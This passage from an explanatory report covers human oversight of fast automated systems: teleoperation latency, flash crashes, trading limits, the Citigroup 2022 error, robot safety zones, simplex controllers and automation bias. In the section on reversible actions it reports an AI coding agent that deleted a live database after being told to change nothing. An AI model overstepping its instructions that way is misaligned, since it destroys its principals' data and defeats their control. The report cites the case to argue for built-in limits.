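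Motional's figures differ by direction, probably because vehicles send video and receive only short messages. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports a similar gap in an experiment over a real wireless network, with delays of about 300 milliseconds from the vehicle to the operator and 100 back. Processing the video can take longer than sending it. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) describes an earlier test in which the mobile network added a median of 36 milliseconds compared with a cable, but the total delay from camera to screen was 150 to 200 milliseconds.

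Waymo argued that network infrastructure matters more than physical distance. Senator Markey's office replied that Waymo's own latency was two-thirds higher for agents abroad than for those in the United States. Both points can be true. Distance evidently adds some delay, but the 100 milliseconds it may account for is small compared with the seconds a whole exchange takes.

The senator had also asked how long a vehicle waits before a person begins to deal with its request, and how long it then takes to carry out an instruction. Most of the companies' figures leave out these times. Motional says in its letter that it assesses its agents partly on how long they take to connect and resolve a request, but it does not give that time. The published figures therefore measure transmission, and give little indication of how long a person takes to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response.

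### The 300-millisecond threshold

Senator Markey's office cited research finding that a latency of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The source is a driving-simulator experiment that Neumeier and five colleagues published in 2019 and Neumeier reprinted in his thesis. Twenty-eight people with no training in remote driving each drove a winding road, drove a slalom between pylons and completed a parking task. They did all three with no added delay and with added delays of 150 and 300 milliseconds each way. The simulator itself added about 67 milliseconds.

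With a delay of 300 milliseconds each way (600 for the round trip), people drove clearly worse. In the slalom they left their lane more often, held a less steady line and slowed from a median of 20 kilometres per hour to 15. With 150 milliseconds each way they kept to their lane about as well as with no delay, but they steered more sharply in the slalom and braked harder on the winding road. They also found the driving more tiring, and their median workload score rose from 4.5 to 7.5. It reached 13 with the longest delay. Delay made no measurable difference to parking.

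Neumeier and his colleagues concluded that trained operators might cope with a round-trip delay below 300 milliseconds. Senator Markey's office compared this threshold with the companies' one-way delays, which made the companies look faster than they were. Only May Mobility's round-trip delay in the table is under 300 milliseconds. But the threshold applies to continuous steering and braking. The companies say their remote staff do not do this, except that Tesla's do as a last resort.

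A delay of 300 milliseconds is also not a sharp boundary between safe and dangerous. In the slide presentation *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks*, Neumeier (2019) took it as the tolerable total and subtracted 50 milliseconds for sensors and actuators, leaving 250 for the network. His later calculation for Ingolstadt allowed 125 for sensors and actuators, which would leave only 175 for the network. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), the speed and accuracy of people operating a small robot first fell significantly at a broadly similar delay, between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

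Trautmannsheimer and colleagues found a milder effect at longer delays. Their 25 participants drove a simulated car past roadworks, rolling obstacles and pedestrians, with total delays of roughly 500 to 700 milliseconds. Adding delay increased the drivers' workload but only modestly affected their driving. With 300 milliseconds of added delay, they drove at practically the same speed as in the best condition if the video was good, but not if it was poor. The best condition already had a delay of 413 milliseconds, so the experiment can't show how their driving would compare with driving without delay. The results suggest that better video, as well as a faster connection, could improve remote driving.

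### Why advice tolerates more delay

The companies say that latency matters less for advice than for driving, because the vehicle handles anything urgent by itself. Waymo says in its letter that its requests for help aren't designed to avoid collisions in real time. Asked about latency, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, said that a lorry should stay safe even if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. Motional's vehicles are usually stationary or moving very slowly when they ask for help.

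The argument is reasonable for a vehicle that can wait safely, because the time to harm is then much longer and an extra tenth of a second makes little difference. Senator Markey's office acknowledged that no research or federal standard had identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance, but objected that the argument depends on the vehicle always being able to reach a safe stop without help. A car that stops in a live traffic lane, for instance, still has limited time to get help.

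Advice can also go out of date before it arrives. A path round a parked van stays valid for minutes, whereas the correct answer to "is this school bus still loading?" can change within seconds. Zoox told Senator Markey that its vehicles would not act on stale advice that conflicts with reality. A vehicle can check whether a suggested path is clear, but it is less able to check an answer about a scene it couldn't interpret. In the Austin school bus case, the car accepted a wrong answer, and Markey's office asked whether a slow connection had given the agent an outdated view. The preliminary findings do not settle this.

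According to Motional's letter, unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, because its vehicles can now get round most of them. If the remaining requests concern scenes that change more quickly, a company could need faster answers even as its vehicles request help less often. Senator Markey's office announced in 2026 that he would introduce a bill to set latency standards for remote assistance. A limit on transmission time alone would not address the need for faster answers, since most of the delay comes from the person.

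### Price moves too fast for people

In financial markets, a crash or spike in prices can start and finish before a person can react. Johnson and colleagues searched American share prices between 2006 and 2011 for crashes and spikes that lasted less than 1.5 seconds. They counted a crash when a price fell at least ten times without rising, by more than 0.8% in total, and a spike when a price rose in the same way. They found 18,520, more than ten for each trading day. One crash lasted 25 milliseconds, an eighth of the time a person needs to press a button when a light comes on.

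Johnson and colleagues argued that these events mark a switch from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone. The sizes of events that lasted longer than a second followed a power law, a pattern in which larger moves become steadily rarer and which economists also find in slower markets. The pattern broke down when they included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950, durations close to their benchmarks for human recognition and reaction. They suggested that crashes drew the faster response because most investors own shares and fear a fall more than a rise.

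Johnson and colleagues explained the switch with a model in which *N* traders each choose among strategies based on the last *m* price moves. The model has 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. When there are more strategies than traders, few traders do the same thing at once, and large moves are rare. If traders outnumber strategies, many of them use the same strategy and push the price together. The researchers assumed that *m* is small for very fast programs, because those programs have to be simple. With *m* at 3, there are only 16 strategies, and 1,000 traders would average more than 60 to each.

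The model fits the general pattern, but the data did not identify who was trading. Johnson and colleagues inferred from the speed of the events that machines were responsible, and accepted that deciding between explanations might require data on the identity of the trades. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2013.

Later work supports their finding that such events are common but casts doubt on the cause. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) applied nearly the same definition to 100 heavily traded American shares and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 492 happened on 28 January, including 444 in American Airlines, during a short squeeze, in which people who had bet on falling prices rushed to buy shares back. Without that day, the 2021 total would still be nearly twice the 2014 total, although the two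 samples had only 81 companies in common.

Henrichs and colleagues attribute most of these events to brief shortages of liquidity, meaning offers to buy or sell near the current price. If traders cancel many of their offers, even a modest order can use up the rest and move the price a long way. Three findings support this. The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened before the events began, the largest jumps tended to involve little trading, and most events came just after the main session opened or closed, when traders cancel many offers. In an earlier analysis, the same group found that 60% of the events in 2007 and 2008 were each triggered by a single large order.

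A person can cancel offers or send a large order as well as a program can, so the speed of a crash does not prove that a machine started it. Either way, people cannot stop the crash by hand and can respond only afterwards. They may have reason to, because most prices did not rebound immediately. Henrichs and colleagues found that the next 50 to 100 trades generally determined whether a price recovered. In a busy share, those trades can take only seconds, so the price may recover before a trader has worked out what happened.

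### What people can still do at each timescale

The time to harm limits which of the five points of intervention people can use, but they have more options if the system can pause safely or its actions are reversible. When a system can pause safely, as a stationary lorry or an order awaiting approval can, people have time to approve decisions and answer questions however fast the machine runs. When its actions are reversible, people can correct them later. An exchange can cancel trades that took microseconds, for example, though nobody can undo a collision. The table applies to systems that keep running and harm that is irreversible.

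| Time to harm | Example | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Microseconds | An exchange matches two orders | Set limits beforehand |
| 1 to 200 milliseconds | A share price crashes in 25 milliseconds | Set limits beforehand |
| 0.2 to 1 second | A warning sounds just before a crash | Set limits beforehand; at best, press a stop button already under the hand |
| 1 to 10 seconds | A pedestrian steps out in front of a car | Also take over or stop the system, if already watching; approve or veto a simple, familiar case |
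| 10 seconds to several minutes | A faulty algorithm loses money steadily | Also answer the machine's questions; take over or stop the system after turning from other work |
| Several minutes to hours | The price of nickel doubles overnight | All of these, with time to consult senior staff |

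## Limits set before the system acts

When a system can do harm faster than anyone can react, people have to set its operating limits in advance. Software or hardware then enforces those limits on every action, with almost no delay and with the same consistency throughout the day. But the limits depend on judgements people made, perhaps months earlier, about conditions they had to guess.

### The checks an order passes

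The fund manager in the earlier example buys 200,000 shares in orders of 100, at an assumed price of $50 a share. The firm's software checks each order against several limits before sending it to the exchange. Article 15 of RTS 6 requires a price collar, a maximum order value and volume, a message limit, a throttle on repeated execution, and limits on market and credit risk. Article 8 also requires limits on the position a strategy may build up. Firms choose the numbers themselves, so the settings in this table are invented.

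| Check | What it blocks | Example setting |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | An order priced too far from the market | 2% above the last price |
| Maximum order value | An order worth too much money | $25,000 |
| Maximum order volume | An order for too many shares | 500 shares |
| Message limit | Too many new, changed or cancelled orders | 5 a second |
| Position limit | A total holding that grows too large | 200,000 shares |
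| Execution throttle | A strategy that keeps repeating itself | 2,500 purchases, then the program stops |

Some of these checks overlap but catch different mistakes. At $50 a share, the value and volume limits both cap an order at 500 shares. If the trader types the code of a $600 share by mistake, an order for 100 shares passes the volume limit but fails the value limit, because it is worth $60,000. RTS 6 requires the price collar to apply over a period of time as well as to each order. Otherwise a program could raise the price in ten steps of 2%, each acceptable by itself, and end up paying 22% more.

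The message limit restricts how fast an algorithm can send orders. At 5 messages a second, the faulty algorithm in the earlier example would send 75 orders before the trader stopped it, instead of 15,000.

The limits on single orders would not stop a program that lost count of its purchases and kept buying 100 shares at a time. In its guidance, *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the EU markets regulator ESMA therefore expects firms to check the original large order, each small order it is split into and the running total. The lack of a limit on the total contributed to Citigroup's error in May 2022, when a trader's mistaken order to trade a basket of shares passed checks that applied to its parts.

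The broker and the exchange usually run further checks on an order, but ESMA tells firms not to rely solely on the exchange's checks. In its *Algorithmic Trading Briefing Note* (2015), the Senior Supervisors Group, made up of financial regulators from ten countries and the EU, recommended several different controls at several stages, so that one control may catch an error another misses. It also advised firms to start a new algorithm under tighter limits on price, position and the number of markets it can reach.

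### Who sets the limits, and who may change them

ESMA expects a firm's trading, risk management and compliance staff to set the limits together, with technical support. Traders know how the market behaves, risk managers know how much the firm can afford to lose, and compliance staff know the law. Traders who set limits alone have a reason to prefer loose ones, because a blocked order may mean a lost profit.

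A hard block stops an order, while a soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who may go ahead anyway. ESMA recommends requiring the trader to do something deliberate first, such as retyping the order. Firms may let traders choose their own soft-block thresholds if the traders are trained to do so. In the example above, a soft block might warn at 300 shares and the hard block stop the order at 500.

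ESMA's guidance requires firms to have hard blocks and strongly recommends soft ones. A trader may not override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, or avoid it by splitting the order into smaller ones. Changing the threshold requires a thorough review that involves risk management and compliance. A block that the trading desk can lift by itself doesn't count as a hard block, even if the firm calls it one.

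RTS 6 lets a firm submit a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, and only if risk management verifies it and a designated person authorises it. The permission is temporary and covers one specific trade. This can work for a large planned purchase, but it is too slow for a program whose prices go out of date in milliseconds. Once the throttle has disabled a program, only a designated member of staff may turn it on again.

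In the United States, the main requirement is the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. Their controls must stop orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, appear to have the wrong price or size, or seem to be duplicates. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires these controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. A hedge fund that trades through a broker therefore cannot raise the broker's limits itself. ESMA takes the same position on European firms that give clients direct access.

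The two sets of rules differ more in form than in substance. The European standard lists the types of check, while the American rule focuses mainly on what the checks must prevent and requires the broker's chief executive to certify them every year. Both let the firm choose the numerical limits, and the best-documented failures have occurred in that choice.

### Limits too loose to bind

Merrill Lynch had hard blocks on its orders, but it set the limits so high that they rarely blocked anything. For one stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill allowed a single order of 5 million shares, or roughly three months' trading. These figures come from the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), which counts at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014.

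In the most dramatic case, on 17 May 2013, a trader entered an order to sell 400,000 shares of Anadarko Petroleum, worried that it might not go through, and entered another for 150,000 without cancelling the first. Fortune (2016) reported that the price fell from more than $90 to one cent in less than a second. Merrill's control would have allowed an order of 10 million shares, 18 times the size of the two orders together. No person could have intervened in that second, so the control was the only protection, and it was set too high to stop the orders.

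*Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a post on the legal blog SEC Actions, reports that senior managers of the business units had chosen many of the thresholds. ESMA's joint procedure is meant to prevent this arrangement. Merrill paid a $12.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. After the investigation began, it cut some limits from 25 million shares to 50,000. Even 50,000 would be well over half a day's trading in the share that Merrill had capped at 5 million, so a single number can't suit every share. A cap set as a percentage of each share's usual volume would fit better.

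The problem has continued since the case. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, lists unreasonable thresholds among the faults FINRA has found, along with brokers letting a trading venue set their limits. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that firms were still setting unreasonable thresholds and failing to document why they had chosen them. In Europe, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' controls in 2024, following the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Most firms had built such controls into their trading, but practice was "often divergent and not always robust". ESMA responded with the 2026 briefing, which is not binding.

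The test for human overrides also helps with choosing a threshold. Tightening a limit catches more errors (raising *h*) but also blocks more good orders (raising *f*). Merrill's limits had an *f* near zero, which probably made them comfortable to work with, but their *h* was also near zero. ESMA expects firms to record how often each limit triggers. The count is useful, but a limit may never trigger because the trading desk is careful or because the threshold is useless. Replaying known mistakes, such as Anadarko's duplicate order, against the limit would help show which is true.

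### Limits that go out of date

A threshold that was right when people chose it can become wrong as conditions change. If a share's daily volume falls from 2 million to 200,000, a cap of 20,000 shares per order goes from 1% of the day's trading to 10%. Firms also loosen limits for a busy day and forget to tighten them again. FINRA therefore recommends making sure that temporarily changed limits return to their earlier values.

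ESMA wants firms to recalibrate their limits regularly and to test them before use, after any event suggesting that they may not be working, and after a major change in the market. ESMA also considers it good practice for firms, where feasible, to measure how far their own orders move prices during the day and adjust the limits accordingly. These adjustments keep the limits current, but they also mean that software is changing the limits on other software. People would still need to set an outer limit that the adjustments cannot exceed.

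Limits go out of date faster when a program uses AI, because the program keeps changing. ESMA warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For example, twenty adjustments that each raise a program's typical order size by 5% would together multiply it by about 2.7. ESMA says firms should consider retesting a system after certain changes, including retraining a machine-learning component.

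The briefing also describes firms that use deep learning, reinforcement learning or generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional programs then turn into orders, often with no human intervention. It asks firms to allow for the risks of those signals when they design their limits. A limit on orders can block a purchase of 5 million shares even if nobody understands why the model signalled it. But choosing a good threshold still requires some idea of how badly the model might go wrong, and past orders are a poor guide if the model has since changed.

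ESMA notes that neither the EU's main law on investment firms nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, and that the EU's AI Act does not currently treat trading algorithms as high-risk. ESMA therefore relies on general duties, under which firms should cover AI in their annual self-assessment and be able to explain how it affects their algorithms' decisions.

### Keeping people and robots apart

A factory robot needs a limit for the same reason a trading program does. If a worker walks towards a moving arm, a supervisor across the room can't be relied on to stop the arm in time. One common protection is speed and separation monitoring, in which a sensor measures the distance to the nearest person and the robot slows down or stops before it can touch them.

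Engineers calculate the necessary distance from the movements that could still happen after the sensor detects somebody. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, give a formula that can be written as

S = v_h·(t_r + t_s) + v_r·t_r + b + C

where

- *v_h* is the person's speed and *v_r* is the robot's;
- *t_r* is the time the safety system takes to react;
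- *t_s* is the time the robot then takes to stop, and *b* is the distance it covers while stopping;
- *C* is an allowance for sensor error and for how far an arm or hand can reach into the zone before the sensor detects it.

The usual value for the person's speed is 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot then takes another 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop.

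- The person walks 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 metres.
- The robot moves 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres before it starts to brake.
- The robot moves another 0.15 metres while braking.

The total is 0.89 metres before allowances, and nearly three-quarters of that is the person's own movement. The formula assumes that the person keeps walking towards the robot, so safety does not depend on the person noticing anything.

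A faster robot needs more distance from people because it takes longer to stop, and the person keeps walking meanwhile. With the same reaction time and equally hard braking, halving the speed reduces the distance needed to 0.49 metres, while doubling the speed increases it to 1.92 metres. Many installations therefore use two zones. In those Bajrami and colleagues studied, the robot runs at full speed when nobody is in the outer zone, slows steadily as a person approaches, and stops if the person enters the inner zone.

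The current rules are in ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025. The separation formula used to be in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016. ISO (2025) moved most of that specification into the second part of the standard and put the separation distance in an annex that forms part of the requirements. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the revision also made the requirements for safety-related control systems more detailed.

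The new text no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because only a whole application, including the tool the robot holds, can be tested as collaborative. For example, an arm that is harmless with a sponge may be dangerous with a blade.

One part of the standard is slightly out of date because it cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, which covers how fast people approach machines. According to the trade publication Motion and Mechatronics, the 2024 edition revises the distance formula and adds calculations for distances that change as people and machines move.

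### When a safe limit blocks useful work

A safety engineer normally sets the zones for the worst case when a robot is installed. Bajrami and colleagues tested whether people could set them better with data. They mounted cameras near robots in two working factories and recorded where people stood and walked over several shifts. Software then replayed those movements with different zone sizes and counted how many stops each size would have caused.

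A larger zone lets the robot move faster, but people passing by stop it more often. For one robot, the software recommended reducing the safety distance from 1.744 metres to 1.435. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two sites. The software only made recommendations, which a safety engineer had to review, so a camera error could not make the robot unsafe.

Even so, the researchers could not recruit any other companies. The two that took part were reluctant to change a safety design that had passed its acceptance test, because any change requires a new risk assessment. In an earlier survey of German firms that install robots, 66% of respondents said safety data would help them assess risks, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a robot already in use. This reluctance keeps outdated limits in place, but it also prevents a manager from shrinking a zone to meet a production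 target.

A cautious limit can stop nearly all the work if people are constantly nearby. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm repeating a task for 15,000 seconds, with recorded human movements around it. With a standard monitor, which assumes a person keeps approaching at a constant speed, the robot completed only 41 laps. Their own controller also used the person's acceleration to predict how close the two would come during an emergency stop. With this controller, the robot completed 789 laps, although it reached 93% of the points on its path instead of all of them.

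The improvement reduces the margin for error. In tests on a real arm, the robot was sometimes still moving towards the person when the distance between them was below the permitted minimum, because it could not reverse instantly. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger allowance, which would reduce the gain.

In financial markets, limits can block correct actions just when conditions are most unusual. During the Swiss franc's jump in January 2015, a collar of 5% around the previous day's price would have blocked every order near the new price, including offers that other traders needed. Somebody then has to judge whether the new price is wrong or the limit is too narrow. The night staff at the London Metal Exchange misjudged this when they disabled the nickel price bands. Firms can decide in advance who may widen a limit, by how much and for how long.

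### A simple controller behind a complex one

Checking actions one at a time is enough for trading orders, which are either within the limits or not. Movement is harder, because a safe position can lead unavoidably to a dangerous one. Engineers deal with this through run-time assurance, also called the simplex design. A complex controller, which might be a neural network, normally runs the system, while a separate monitor checks whether the system is nearing the edge of its envelope. If it is, the monitor switches to a much simpler controller, which engineers have tested thoroughly or proved correct, to bring the system back to safety.

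Lui Sha, a computer scientist who helped develop the design, explained the reasoning in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). One of his examples was the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller has a backup based on the control rules of the older 747.

The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose a delivery robot is approaching the edge of a loading dock at its top speed of 2 metres per second. If it can slow by 2 metres per second every second, it needs 1 metre to stop. A monitor that checks its position ten times a second must switch at least 1.2 metres from the edge, because the robot can travel another 0.2 metres between checks. Engineers therefore have to work out every combination of position and speed from which the simple controller can still stop the robot, and keep the robot within those combinations while the complex controller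 is in charge.

The F-16's ground-collision system works on the same principle, with the pilot in place of the complex controller. The design is attractive for AI because nobody has to verify the complex controller. Safety depends on the monitor, the simple controller and the sensors that both rely on. If the sensors miss the edge of the dock, the monitor will not switch to the simple controller.

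The simple controller also needs a safe state to bring the system to. Stopping is usually enough for a robot arm but not for a car in a live traffic lane. People have to choose this state in advance, along with when the monitor should switch to the simple controller and under what conditions the complex controller can take over again.

The robot controller that Parma and colleagues built includes a simple fallback of this kind. If it can find no command that satisfies all its constraints, it abandons the task and brakes as hard as the motors allow. If the calculation misses its deadline of 2 milliseconds, the controller repeats the previous command. This happened in 0.0004% of control cycles, which is about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels only 2 millimetres in one cycle, so an occasional repeat does little harm, but a long run of repeats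 could.

### Allowing only what can be undone

Some limits concern the kind of action more than its size. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes that an accountable person authorise in advance a class of actions that an AI system may take at machine speed. The class would consist of actions that the organisation can reverse soon enough to tolerate a mistake. The system would take these actions freely, and people would review a sample afterwards. All other actions would wait for approval, and the system would be unable to take any that could not wait.

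The proposal is for software security, where attacks can unfold in seconds. For example, a defensive program might block a suspicious internet address, with the block expiring automatically so that a legitimate user blocked by mistake would lose access only for a while. The program could also disconnect a computer from the network if staff had tested a way to reconnect it automatically.

The limit has to be built into the system, because the system may not follow an instruction. Ghanem describes an AI coding agent that deleted a company's live database in 2025 after being explicitly told to change nothing. The company recovered the data from a backup. The agent's maker then added automatic separation of test and live data, better tools for undoing changes, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

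Ghanem's detailed rules are looser than the general idea, because they also allow an urgent action that is hard to reverse if an independent check can verify that it is right. Some such exception is necessary. A car's airbag, for example, can't be undone, but it must inflate within a few hundredths of a second of a crash, which leaves no time to wait for permission. The exception also removes much of the protection, because safety then depends on how good the check is.

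Ghanem accepts that physical systems need separate treatment because their actions are often irreversible. Even in trading, a program can cancel an order only until somebody accepts it, and reversing a completed trade requires the exchange's help or another trade at a new price. Whether an action is reversible can also depend on when it happens. A robot arm can move back to where it started, but this doesn't undo an injury it caused on the way. The person who sets the envelope therefore has to consider where and when the system will act, as well as what it will do. Ghanem would let only people change the envelope, however much the system does within it.

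## Approving decisions one at a time

Limits catch only the mistakes that somebody anticipated when setting them. Having a person approve or reject individual decisions may catch some of the others, but only if that person has time to look at each decision and actually does.

### Approval and veto

An approval rule prevents the system from acting until a person agrees, while a veto rule lets it act unless a person objects within a set time. Both require the same attention, but they differ in speed and in what happens when attention lapses.

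Suppose a machine makes 3,600 decisions an hour and a person needs ten seconds to check each one. The person can then check 360 an hour. Under an approval rule, the system slows to the person's pace and 90% of the decisions wait. A veto rule lets the machine run at full speed, but 90% of the decisions go ahead unchecked.

Suppose the machine slows down enough for the person to keep up, but the person is distracted during 1,000 decisions. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, 990 of those decisions are right and 10 are wrong. An approval rule holds up all 1,000, while a veto rule lets them all through. Approval is therefore better if a wrong action does more than 99 times as much harm as holding up a right one. It suits a large share order, which can usually wait a minute with little harm. A veto is safer when a missile is seconds from a ship, because holding up the right decision may lose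 the ship.

A system that needs approval for each decision can't act while the person is absent, but the person may still approve bad decisions out of habit. Soft blocks on trading screens require this kind of approval, holding an order until the trader overrides a warning. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London entered an order more than 7,000 times too large and clicked through two soft blocks.

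### Citigroup's error, minute by minute

Two regulators, the FCA and the PRA, each reconstructed the morning in a *Final Notice* (2024). The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms.

The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. It was a bank holiday, and a tool for building such a basket of shares was not working, so the trader typed the order straight into the order screen. The screen had separate fields for the dollar value and the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so this created 349 orders worth about $444 billion in total.

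The trader did check the size. One field normally multiplied the units by the index price to show the basket's value, but the price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the screen showed the true total, but the trader did not check them.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The desk that monitors the bank's own algorithmic orders hands over to another desk, because its staff are on leave |
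| 08:54 | The trader enters 58 million in the wrong field |
| 08:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling; the trader clicks "Override soft warnings", and hard blocks stop 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| 08:56 | A second pop-up shows the other 291 orders and their total, about $196 billion; the trader clicks "OK" |
| 08:56:40 | The trading system rejects seven more orders and begins selling the remaining 284, worth $189 billion; within six seconds it sends the monitoring desk 284 alerts |
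| 09:07 | The trader opens a separate risk system, expecting to see the bank $1.075 billion long, and finds it $800 million short and falling fast |
| 09:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the order |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team emails the first desk about the alerts, gets no reply, and follows up four hours later |

The trader cancelled the order about 14 minutes after the selling began. By then the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades and paid fines of £61.6 million to the two regulators.

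Neither monitoring team helped. The first, a desk that normally watched clients' orders, was covering for absent colleagues and escalated none of the 284 alerts. Its staff were phoning other trading desks and reading the newswires to find out why the market was falling. A senior manager told them that Citigroup's own order was the cause, but by then the trader had cancelled it. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, including those for most of the money involved.

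### Which controls worked

The controls that worked did so without anyone having to read a warning. Hard blocks immediately removed more than half the value of the basket. While the algorithm was selling, four automatic controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion, leaving 42 orders worth $24.6 billion. The algorithm also spread the sales over the day, so in 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion. The trader then found the error on a screen that showed the bank's whole position, where the figure was plainly wrong.

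A hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The London desk had only a soft block on the total, set at $100 million.

That soft block triggered, but its warning was at the bottom of the list, nearly 40 screens down. It also gave no total, because the software lacked the market data to calculate one. The pop-up mixed 65 hard-block messages with almost 650 soft ones, and a single click overrode all the soft ones, even if the trader hadn't scrolled through them.

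Poor layout doesn't explain why the trader clicked "OK" on the second pop-up, which showed a total more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. The regulators don't give a reason, but habit is a likely one. In November 2020, according to the PRA, a trader on the same desk closed a warning and sent a basket with the wrong price limits. That trader said the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. That year, Citigroup's auditors found that nobody in its European share-trading business was monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate.

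Within two weeks of the 2022 error, Citigroup added a $4 billion hard block on baskets in London and cut the limit on each order within a basket from $2 billion to $250 million. These changes would have stopped the $444 billion basket. But a trader who typed $580 million instead of $58 million would still be well under the basket limit, so catching that mistake would probably depend on the trader reading a soft warning.

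### Automation bias

At Citigroup, the software warned the trader. An approver's task is harder when the software recommends the wrong action, because of automation bias. This bias leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999. They had 80 students use a simple flight simulator, following a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges. They had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told both groups that the ordinary instruments were 100% reliable, Aviation Today (2000) reported.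 They also warned the students with the aid that it could be wrong.

In the experiment reported in Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, the aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the map or a gauge on the same screen contradicted each one. Yet they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were.

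The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. But the aid also caused errors that people working alone rarely made, and a firm that measured only the average would not notice them.

Skitka then tested whether people dismiss the contrary evidence or never look at it. She gave 70 students written scenarios in which a flight computer and the engine gauges disagreed about which engine had failed, and told them how reliable each source was. The students generally chose the more reliable source, whether or not it was automated. This suggests that the students in the simulator had not checked the gauges before acting. If so, showing the contrary evidence beside the recommendation should help.

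Much of the recent evidence comes from doctors using current AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 questions about skin disease, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer. This happened in 15 of the 23 cases where the doctor thought at least one source supported the model's answer, and in 2 of the 25 where the doctor thought none did.

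These 17 cases are 35% of those in which the doctor could have been misled, but only 2.3% of all 736 decisions. Studies that report only the share of all decisions can make automation bias look negligible. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), adopting wrong advice made pathologists' judgements worse in 0.2% of observations. That figure may be low because the pathologists resisted wrong advice or because the model gave little of it. The rate was higher in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where wrong advice overturned correct judgements in 38 of 560 assessments of tissue images (7%), while right advice corrected wrong judgements in only 29. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

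Experience reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

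Experiments may exaggerate automation bias, since participants have less reason to be careful than people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it used experts on realistic tasks, and the other studies of this kind found weaker evidence of it. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, doctors who received a chatbot's assessment wrote practically the same notes as doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors did not simply copy the assessment, but it does not show how they would have treated a wrong one.

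People can also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls this algorithm aversion and cites the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it. In the override test, algorithm aversion raises *f*, the share of the machine's correct decisions that a person spoils.

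### Why people ignore alarms

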